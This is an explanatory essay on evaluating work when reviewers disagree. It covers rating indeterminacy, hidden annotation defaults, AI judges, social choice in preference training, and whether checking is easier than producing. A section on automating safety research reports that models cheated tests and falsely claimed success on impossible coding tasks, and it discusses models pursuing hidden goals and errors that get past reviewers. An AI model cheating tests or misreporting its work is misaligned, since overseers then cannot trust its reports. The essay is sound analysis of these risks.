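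The full distribution shows that reviewers disagree but gives the city little to act on. Scores by group are more useful here because the groups differ so clearly. However, somebody has to choose the groups, and grouping reviewers by profession can hide differences by age or neighbourhood. Four specialists are also too few to represent all disabled passengers.

The city needs a decision, and if the head of transport makes it, residents know whom to challenge. The main objection is that this replaces ten opinions with one, but the city loses little if it publishes the decision with the scores by group and the reasons on each side.

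### Reviewers who would accept either answer

Some reviewers may think "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are both defensible verdicts on the chapter, but they have to tick just one on the form. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how this forced choice affects tests of AI judges. They later named the problem rating indeterminacy.

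In their model, each reviewer has a response set, which contains every answer the reviewer considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the set can be "yes", "no" or both. A reviewer may report the wrong set through inattention, and the form then forces a choice from whatever set they have in mind:

forced choices = F × E × response sets

E is a table of probabilities for slips of attention, and F gives the probability that someone with a particular set picks each answer.

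To see why F matters, ignore slips and say that 50% of reviewers accept only "yes", 20% accept only "no" and 30% accept both. If a share f of that last group ticks "yes", then:

share ticking "yes" = 0.5 + 0.3f

The result can be anywhere from 50% to 80% without any change in what reviewers think of the chapter. If those who accept both answers are cautious and always tick "no", it is 50%. The city then compares two AI judges with these reviewers, running each judge many times:

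| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Either | Ticks "yes" | Accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Flexible judge | 50% | 20% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Rigid judge | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The rigid judge matches the reviewers' ticks perfectly, so it would score highest on a standard test. But the flexible judge matches the reviewers' opinions and differs only in how it breaks ties. If the city's rule is to pass a chapter that at least 60% of people find acceptable, the flexible judge leads to the same decision as the reviewers, while the rigid judge leads to the opposite one.

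Guerdan and colleagues found that real judges differ in how they choose when more than one answer seems reasonable. When models that had called a summary "not fluent" could tick every reasonable answer, the estimated chance that they would also tick "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models. On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error. On another task, the usual measure led to the right choice of judge.

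The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. That figure depends on an assumption about how often someone who ticked one answer would also have accepted the other. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the study simulated human response sets by varying that rate.

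The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "either is defensible" option to the form. Reviewers could also tick every answer they find reasonable, though this takes more thought. If reviewers have already made forced choices, a city can ask people to rate a small subset both ways and use it to estimate F. In the simulations, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as knowing F exactly.

### Disputes settled by default

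A published label may be one person's opinion without readers knowing it. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) examined the records behind a benchmark for finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers. The benchmark contains 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators marked each text separately, and a third pass was meant to settle their disagreements.

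The third pass missed some of the disagreements, and in 98.7% of those cases the production process kept the first annotator's version. This affected 10.6% of all texts, and no released description of the benchmark mentions the rule. There was no obvious reason to favour the first annotator. In disagreements that got a third pass, the final label matched the second annotator's slightly more often (42.3%) than the first's (38.5%).

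Experts had also relabelled a sample of the texts from scratch, so Kulshreshtha and colleagues could score each annotator against two sets of "correct" answers. They did this with 2,628 texts, using the F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Labels treated as correct | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's gold labels | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| The experts' labels | 86.7 | 86.8 |

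The first annotator's lead disappears when scores are based on the experts' labels. Much of that lead was probably circular, because the gold labels were partly copied from the first annotator's work. An AI system with the same habits might get a similar advantage, but the study scored only people, so the size of the effect on models is unknown.

Most of the disputes seem to have been about conventions, such as whether a title is part of a name. When both annotators marked exactly the same words, they agreed on the type of data 97% of the time. The benchmark's makers hid another disagreement by putting national identity numbers and tax numbers into one class. An internal analysis had found that annotators often confused two of the types in that class.

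Anyone who has kept the individual annotations can check for a hidden default by counting how often the gold labels exactly match each annotator's labels. In this sample, the gold labels matched the first annotator's on 83.4% of texts and the second's on 76.1%, while the experts' labels matched each annotator's on about 70.5%. Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing the individual annotations, the rule for combining them, and how much scores change when another defensible set of labels replaces the gold ones.

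### AI judges that take sides

A city might expect an AI judge to declare a tie when informed people are evenly split. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges do this, using a "no-consensus" benchmark. It draws on ten datasets of questions with two defensible answers, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. When the researchers selected questions using records of human answers, they generally kept only those where neither answer had more than 70% support.

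Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the questions directly and judged short texts that argued for opposite answers. In debates, two copies of the same model argued opposite sides and a third copy judged them. Every role allowed a neutral verdict.

On controversial questions, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when the models compared two opposing texts side by side than when they answered directly. Scoring each text separately gave mixed results, and on ambiguous language four of the five models became more neutral. The researchers also ran debates with a different model as the judge, and the number of ties depended mainly on which model was judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever model had argued.

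The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because someone can regard a question as open and still think that one essay about it is better argued. The transcripts suggest that the models paid close attention to reasoning and presentation. But a user who reads the winning essay as the right answer will end up taking a side, and often a different one if they switch judges. These are old models, so newer ones may behave differently.

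Neutrality is also sometimes the wrong response to disagreement. Radharapu and colleagues point out that countries have different laws on alcohol, and a developer may want a model to follow local law. Similarly, if a city has already adopted a 400-metre standard, an AI judge is wrong to call the access chapter a tie.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Voting can fail even if everyone votes honestly and thinks consistently. Three reviewers agree that the city should adopt Plan A only if its numbers are sound and it is fair. They vote as follows:

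| | Are the numbers sound? | Is it fair? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for adopting the plan, but a majority also rejects the plan itself. If the city counts only the votes on the two reasons, it adopts a plan that two of the three reviewers oppose. If it counts only the votes on the plan, it rejects the plan without being able to name a fault that most reviewers see. Voting on the reasons also rewards dishonesty, because Reviewer 2, who thinks the plan is unfair, could block it by pretending to doubt the numbers.

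The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. For questions connected in this way, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of judgements from each reviewer
- give every reviewer equal influence
- settle each question from the answers to that question alone, using the same method for all of them
- always produce complete and consistent verdicts

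Voting on the reasons and deducing the conclusion gives up the third requirement, because the votes on adoption no longer count.

A different problem arises when the city adds a third plan, C, and three council members rank the options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
| Member 2 | Plan B | Plan C | Plan A |
| Member 3 | Plan C | Plan A | Plan B |

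Two of the three council members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. C wins if the council votes on A and B first and then puts the winner against C, but A wins if it starts with B and C.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that replacing majority voting with another way of combining rankings cannot remove every such difficulty. With at least two voters and three options, no rule meets all these conditions:

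- It turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete group ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow's theorem shows that a vote can go wrong, not that every vote will. If three members each chose one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, would produce a cycle. With an odd number of members, cycles can't occur if they all place the plans on the same line from most ridership to most coverage, and each likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite. Member 3 doesn't meet this condition if B lies between A and C, because that member prefers both ends to the middle.

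The theorem also applies only to rankings. Adding up scores avoids it, but this requires assuming that one reviewer's 4 means the same as another's, which is false when some reviewers are more severe than others.

### The voting rule inside preference training

Chatbot developers also combine many people's preferences, usually without describing it as a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two AI answers. A reward model learns to give every answer a score u that predicts these choices, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula is:

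chance that a beats b = eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾)

Standard preference learning gives each answer a single score, so it treats disagreement between people as random noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved what these scores measure when people want different things and the training data do not record who made each choice. With unlimited data on every pair, the scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

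For example, five reviewers rank three drafts of the bus report. Three rank them X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X.

| Draft | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

X would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote, but training would favour Y. Without Z in the data, X would beat Y by 60% to 40%. Including Z, a draft that nobody ranks first, therefore reverses the order of X and Y, which Arrow's third condition rules out. X's three supporters could restore its lead by falsely ranking Y last, which would give X 60%, Z 50% and Y 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive to misreport.

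One argument for choosing Y is that every reviewer ranks it first or second, while two rank X last. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of later work, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics reply that the method rewards bland answers.

Pooling preferences can also seriously harm a minority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 10, mentioning it brings an average gain of 1.2 points. Users would still prefer answers that leave it out by four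 to one, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the person cares.

According to Halpern and colleagues, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain conditions, reveal enough to tell a population that is mostly indifferent from one that is bitterly divided. The survey also describes several ways in which apparently technical choices change the result:

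- Some developers reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before training. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example above, the winner changes from Y to X.
- Near-copies of an answer can change the scores of unrelated answers. An AI system that writes many versions of the same draft can therefore influence the result.
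- A reward model has to score all answers with one limited set of parameters. It can end up ranking an answer below one that every rater considers worse.

Which pairs people compare matters too. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a Condorcet cycle, and the three council members show the same effect. Two of the three prefer A to B, and two prefer B to C. If they compare only those pairs, the formula predicts that 80% would prefer A to C, but only one of the three does.

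One proposed solution is a maximal lottery, which chooses among answers at random, with the probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the mixture on average. In the council members' cycle, each plan gets a one-in-three chance. A chatbot can vary its answers this way, but few cities would choose a bus network at random.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, which shows where people disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The share of variation explained by the answers was 0.89 and 0.77 for the two kinds of data separately, but 0.53 when they were combined, so the method detected the mixture without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They then scored each answer by a value near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a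 chatbot into giving harmful answers, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary training. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Using the low end of the range suits safety, but for a bus plan it would give a small group something close to a veto.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Every method gives some people more influence than others, so Gordon and colleagues propose choosing openly whose judgments count. In jury learning, the person who builds a classifier specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would vote on a new item. It then draws many juries that fit the description, takes the verdict of the median jury, and reports how often other juries would have decided differently. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

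They tested this on 107,620 social media comments, each labelled by five people from a pool of 17,280. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the juries implicit in the dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

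The main objection is that whoever picks the jury can pick the result. Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary training also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label the data, and that nobody has to defend its composition. That is a fair reply, but the trial shows only that the moderators' choices made a difference. It did not test whether their communities preferred the new decisions. The jury's votes are also predictions, and a single bus report will never come with thousands of earlier ratings to base them on. The city would have to recruit actual reviewers, though it could still publish its reasons for choosing them and check whether adding one more disability specialist would change the outcome.

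### Deliberation

Reviewers can also talk before they vote. Halpern and colleagues mention the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements a group might jointly accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested it in a 2024 *Science* study with small groups in the UK discussing divisive subjects such as immigration and Brexit. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the discussions left the groups less divided.

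Reviewers can agree on a statement and still disagree on a decision. All ten reviewers of the access chapter might endorse "the network should serve people who find walking difficult" but disagree about 400 metres. People may also give way to a confident colleague or a persuasive mediator. Private ratings before and after the discussion would show how many people changed their minds, and written reasons would help explain why.

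Deliberation can be useful even if nobody's first choice changes. List and colleagues reported in 2013 on a series of deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue with balanced information. People's rankings tended to move closer to a shared line, which is the kind of structure that prevents cycles. Council members who come to see the bus plans as points between ridership and coverage can still want different plans, but majority votes between the plans are then much less likely to produce a cycle.

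### Letting each user set the standard

Some disagreements need no common answer. If one council member wants a two-page summary and another wants every calculation, an AI agent can write both. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a user's preferences from a handful of choices by treating each person as a different mixture of a few common tastes. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which simply raising or lowering a toxicity classifier's scores by a fixed amount for each annotator made it far more accurate for individual annotators.

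Although these results show that a system can predict personal standards, they don't show that people are better off when it applies them. Halpern and colleagues report concerns that personalised models will narrow what users read and reinforce what they already believe. For example, a council member who cares about ridership might never see the best argument for coverage. Some researchers therefore want limits on what users can change. The agent could adapt the bus report's length and order to each reader but give everyone the same facts and the strongest objection to each plan.

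Personal standards work less well when one person's choice affects others. A user who tolerates insults may want a lenient comment filter, but that does not help the people those comments target. Similarly, the agent could show each council member, including one who wants the 400-metre rule, which plan ranks first under that member's own weights. But the city can build only one network, so the council would still have to choose a plan for everyone.

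## Is disagreement over criteria harder than checking?

Checking can't settle how much ridership and coverage should count, so suppose the council ends its argument by voting to weight them at 60% and 40%. On the scores its members have accepted, Plan A gets 7.0 and Plan B gets 6.8, so the city builds Plan A. But suppose the agent had counted passengers twice when they changed buses, and Plan A deserved 8 for ridership instead of 9. Its correct total would be 6.4, so the city would have built the wrong network by its own standard, even though the council had settled the weights.

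### What more checking can't decide, and what a decision can't correct

A city can lower the chance of missing an important error by spending more on staff, tools and larger samples. That spending doesn't settle how much ridership should count against coverage. Even if a tool could answer every factual question about both networks, including how many passengers each would carry in ten years, a member who gives ridership a weight of 70% and one who gives it 50% could still choose different plans.

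People sometimes spend money on the wrong problem because they confuse disagreement over criteria with difficulty in checking. In Broadband Breakfast's *Automated Content Moderation’s Main Problem is Subjectivity, Not Accuracy, Expert Says*, Feerst, a content moderation expert, says that much of the debate about automated moderation treats subjective disagreements as problems of accuracy. Many platforms ban hate speech that is legal, and people often disagree about whether a particular post breaks the rule. A more accurate classifier would only apply one side's reading of the rule more consistently.

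The argument on the other side is that somebody can settle a standard by deciding. The council has the authority to set a weight for ridership, so it doesn't have to discover the true one. Reviewers can then check the report against that weight, as they could check a plan against Reno's 80/20 policy. Residents who dislike the decision can campaign to reverse it, but an error that nobody has noticed goes unchallenged, and later work may build on it.

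This remedy needs an authority that people accept, and some disputes have none. Which problem is harder therefore depends on whether anyone can settle the standard and whether people find errors in time.

| Work under review | Can anyone settle the standard? | Will an error come to light in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The bus report | Yes, the council can vote. | Partly. The city will count passengers on the network it builds, but never on the other. |
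| A Lean proof of a famous problem | No. Nobody can decide for all mathematicians what proofs are for. | Yes. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately. |
| An assessment of whether a powerful AI system is safe | Largely. Developers agree that it must not secretly work against them. | Perhaps only after the system has done serious harm. |

For the proof, disagreement over criteria is clearly the harder difficulty. For the safety assessment, it is probably checking.

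### How AI-run safety research could pass review and still mislead

Bowkis and colleagues make the most detailed case that undetected errors are dangerous. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on making the next generation of AI safe. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy that system, and it helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even on the assumption that the agents are not sabotaging the work.

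Their argument starts with flawed human judgement. Safety researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. If experts consistently misjudge what such evidence shows, an agent that learns from their feedback will learn the same mistakes.

Training also favours errors that reviewers miss, because it rewards work that they approve. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 papers contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 10 contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers reject about 10 papers. Training on their verdicts then removes all the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. The number of papers with an error falls from 20 to 9, but the number rejected falls from about 10 to about one, so the rejection rate overstates the improvement.

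Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden goals and saves it as "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the test is for. A reviewer who knew to look could fix this in seconds. Other leaks might be harder to spot, since models can sometimes identify a text's author from subtle clues. Agents may eventually use concepts that people can't follow, or invent their own measures of safety. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study aimed at improving the score.

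In most fields, further work eventually exposes such errors. Physicists gave up the aether after new experiments, and a company that trains a disappointing model can try again. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The plan also repeats this risk with each generation. If every assessment had an independent 2% chance of containing an undetected critical error, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 18%.

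The evidence for these steps is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but they include only cases that were caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and they support their prediction that errors will become harder to catch mostly with argument. They propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

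### Testing the argument against its critics

The strongest reply came a year earlier, in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). Carlsmith points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone and also consider the process that produced it. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent. Similarly, an employer can rely on code reviews that catch only innocent mistakes if there is good evidence that the programmer isn't hiding bugs.

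With AI, developers could get such evidence by studying how a model behaves and what happens inside it. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can grade only the first two. Developers could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results there would be some reason to trust its answers at level 3.

Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number. Ordinary science is less clear-cut to evaluate, but experiments and mathematics can check it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith thinks much of AI safety research resembles ordinary science, so agents could do much of it under adequate review, then use it to improve methods for reviewing the conceptual part. For example,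 researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them.

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives some support to the first half of this plan. In it, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour in other models, such as giving in to a user's false belief. For deception, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But every behaviour came with a scoring metric, so the study did not test whether agents can do research that nobody knows how to score.

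Bowkis and colleagues point out that such tests cannot directly measure whether an ability carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. In the physics example, success at level 2 would be evidence about level 3 but not a measurement of it. The string theory test has a similar limit because it needs results that experts already trust, and conceptual research has the fewest of these. Carlsmith concedes this difficulty. He also accepts that combining the evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work, and that there might be no second attempt after a failure.

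The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that developers can build AI researchers as good as the best human experts without major advances that can be assessed only by argument. Bowkis and colleagues worry that one misjudged experiment could invalidate an assessment, however good the rest of the research is.

In online discussions of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter notes that most bad work becomes obvious eventually, because code written to cheat its tests doesn't run properly and a bad head of marketing brings in no customers. This limits the argument about undetected errors to work where failure comes late and is hard to reverse. Another commenter, on LessWrong's copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks safety research is that kind of work, because companies can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by revenue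 but have only fallible human judgement for safety. They conclude that safety research may be inherently harder to automate, however much effort people put in.

The argument about undetected errors shows that reviewers' approval is not enough for a safety assessment, but it leaves open how often a serious error would get through and whether human researchers working to the same deadline would do better.

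### Is checking generally easier than producing?

An older dispute between the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano underlies this one. Christiano, who helped develop amplification and debate, holds that checking work is usually easier than producing it, which would make it practical to delegate safety research to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their differences about AI to this disagreement.

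Wentworth thinks that if he researched almost anything in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He doesn't know what to look for when he buys these things, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. A badly placed screen can give him a sore neck for hours before he works out the cause. He and Christiano have also argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are a bad product whose flaws buyers fail to recognise.

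Outsourced code is a closer parallel to AI work. Wentworth says he could not easily confirm that a contractor's program does what he wants and has no security holes. Formal verification software exists, but describing exactly what he wants in its language could take as much work as writing the program.

In earlier online exchanges, Christiano also used everyday examples: reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, people often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit, and a user can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. Commenters on Wentworth's post add that anyone can test whether a water bottle leaks, but few people could make one. They also say that Wentworth misdescribes Christiano's claim, which is that checking is easier than producing, not that checking is easy. A hidden fault in a refrigerator is evidence against that claim only if building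 a better refrigerator would take less effort than finding the fault.

Wentworth also gives a mathematical counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Christiano replies that the person checking doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that barely qualifies, they can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a reviewer can send back a program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for one that obviously stops.

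That works when the reviewer knows they are unsure, but not when a flawed program looks fine. Christiano proposes having another AI system look for the problem. Finding a security hole may take weeks, but confirming one is usually quick once someone points it out. He looked at entries in a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth objects that jurors are unreliable even when lawyers explain the flaws in each other's cases. He adds that people would rarely notice the examples that would prove him right.

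The experiments with AI critics support both men. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people who read AI-written criticisms found many more of the deliberate flaws, but still missed more than half.

Christiano and Wentworth could also both be right about checking in general and still disagree about AI safety. Christiano argues that catching problems with a meaningful probability is enough to make delegation useful. That may be true of fraud, since the risk of discovery deters dishonest people, but it can't deter an agent from a mistake it doesn't know it is making. Wentworth argues that a single property that is both essential for survival and hard to check is enough to block safe delegation. For AI safety, whether such a property exists matters more than whether most products, such as refrigerators, turn out well.

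### Properties settled by people and by the world

The economist Tom Cunningham offers a way to predict where AI will make checking easier. His *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes internal properties, whose ground truth is human judgement, from external properties, whose ground truth is in the world. His earlier essay *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (2023) gives examples of both. Whether a joke is funny or a picture contains nudity is internal, because it depends only on the content, whereas the truth of a headline and the authenticity of a photograph are external.

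Cunningham expects AI to match human judgement of internal properties closely and cheaply. External properties are harder to judge because a forger with access to the detector can keep altering a fake until it passes. He therefore predicts that an author's reputation will matter less for judging internal properties and more for judging external ones.

In these terms, reviewers' approval of a safety assessment is an internal property, and the AI system's safety is an external one. Bowkis and colleagues worry that training improves approval much faster than safety. For the bus report, an AI judge could learn to predict whether planners will find the passenger forecast convincing, but that would not make the forecast accurate.

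Internal properties are easy to settle only when people agree. Cunningham notes that people label the same content differently from one another, and sometimes from their own earlier labels, so even a perfect classifier can't match every label. Suppose an AI system predicts exactly how ten planners will judge the 800-metre rule. If six accept it and four reject it, the system will reproduce that split with little effort, but the city still won't have a verdict on the rule.

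The effort needed to check a property and its type of ground truth don't always go together, either. Cunningham lists the soundness of a formal proof, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as easy to check. He lists the quality of an academic paper, which is partly a matter of opinion, as hard to check.

He predicts that documents will come with checklists of what AI models have verified, such as accurate facts, consistent logic, a new central idea and readable prose. The bus report's checklist could cover its arithmetic and sources, but it could include "recommends the better plan" only after the council had chosen the weights.

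Cunningham also sketches a model of why cheap checking is so valuable when AI can produce many ideas. Each of n ideas has an unknown payoff, and finding out what it is costs c. The best strategy is to keep checking until one idea's payoff exceeds a threshold σ, and otherwise to take the best idea found. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then:

(1 − σ)² / 2 = c

expected value = σ − σⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)

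In the model, extra ideas add more value when each check subtracts less from the payoff. Going from one idea to ten raises the expected value from 0.42 to 0.60 when a check subtracts 0.08, and from 0.48 to 0.79 when it subtracts 0.02. But the model gives each idea a single payoff. Two council members who weight the criteria differently would give the same bus plan different payoffs, and easier checking would help each of them find their own favourite.

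### Where the two difficulties mix

Few real reviews involve only one of these difficulties. In Wentworth's refrigerator example, part of what he can't check is whether the refrigerator is the best one by his own long-term values, which he says he doesn't fully understand.

Every method of checking also relies on a standard. A random sample can measure an error rate only after someone has decided what counts as an error. A tool that flags consequential decisions needs a definition of "consequential". Suppose that using a distance of 400 metres instead of 800 lowers Plan A's coverage score from 4 to 3.8. With a weight of 60% on ridership, Plan A still wins by 6.9 to 6.8. A tool that flags only choices that change the winner would therefore not flag the choice of distance, even though a member whose district loses access to a stop would want to know about it.

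Splitting the work into parts can also produce small value judgements. Checking the cost of Plan A may involve looking up wages, fuel and maintenance, but someone has to decide whether "cost" includes the time residents lose by walking further.

Disagreements over criteria can also be partly about facts that someone could check. Two planners may disagree about a 400-metre rule because they have different beliefs about how far older residents can walk. A survey might end that dispute, or show that they also disagree about how many people the rule should protect.

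Settling the standard first can save a lot of checking. If ridership has a weight of 60%, Plan A loses its lead when its ridership score falls from 9 to below about 8.7, so reviewers have to examine the passenger forecast very carefully. If the weight is 90%, Plan A wins by 8.5 to 6.2 and keeps its lead unless its ridership score falls below about 6.4, so the forecast could contain much larger errors without changing the recommendation.

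### Tasks that become checkable as models improve

Whether people can check a task also depends on how good the attempts are. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce Irving and colleagues' debate experiment with handwritten digits. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

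GPT-3's code was nonsense. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders, and o1 built a proper debate in one of its three attempts. The programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right, but contained subtle errors such as a missing minus sign that made the two debaters cooperate. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards were substantially correct, including all three by GPT-5.6.

Testing only whether each program worked would have shown almost complete failure until GPT-5, then sudden success, even though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the task would also have looked unsuitable for training with automatic rewards, because nearly all attempts were so bad that a checker could hardly have told them apart. The same 14 requirements became useful once models produced partly correct programs.

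This experiment covers only one task, and the researcher already had a published paper to compare the programs with. It shows that a task with clear criteria can look impossible to check because the attempts are poor. The researcher suggests that research judgement may be improving unnoticed in the same way, but the experiment does not test that. Better models can also make partial progress easier to measure but the remaining mistakes harder to find. Anyone could reject GPT-3's nonsense, but finding a missing minus sign in a better program takes someone who understands the debate.

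Better models might sometimes ease a disagreement over criteria too. If an agent found a Plan C that scored 9 for ridership and 8 for coverage at the same cost, both council members would prefer it to Plans A and B without needing to agree on weights. But once agents have found the best networks the budget allows, any further gain in ridership will again reduce coverage, and the council will have to choose between the two.
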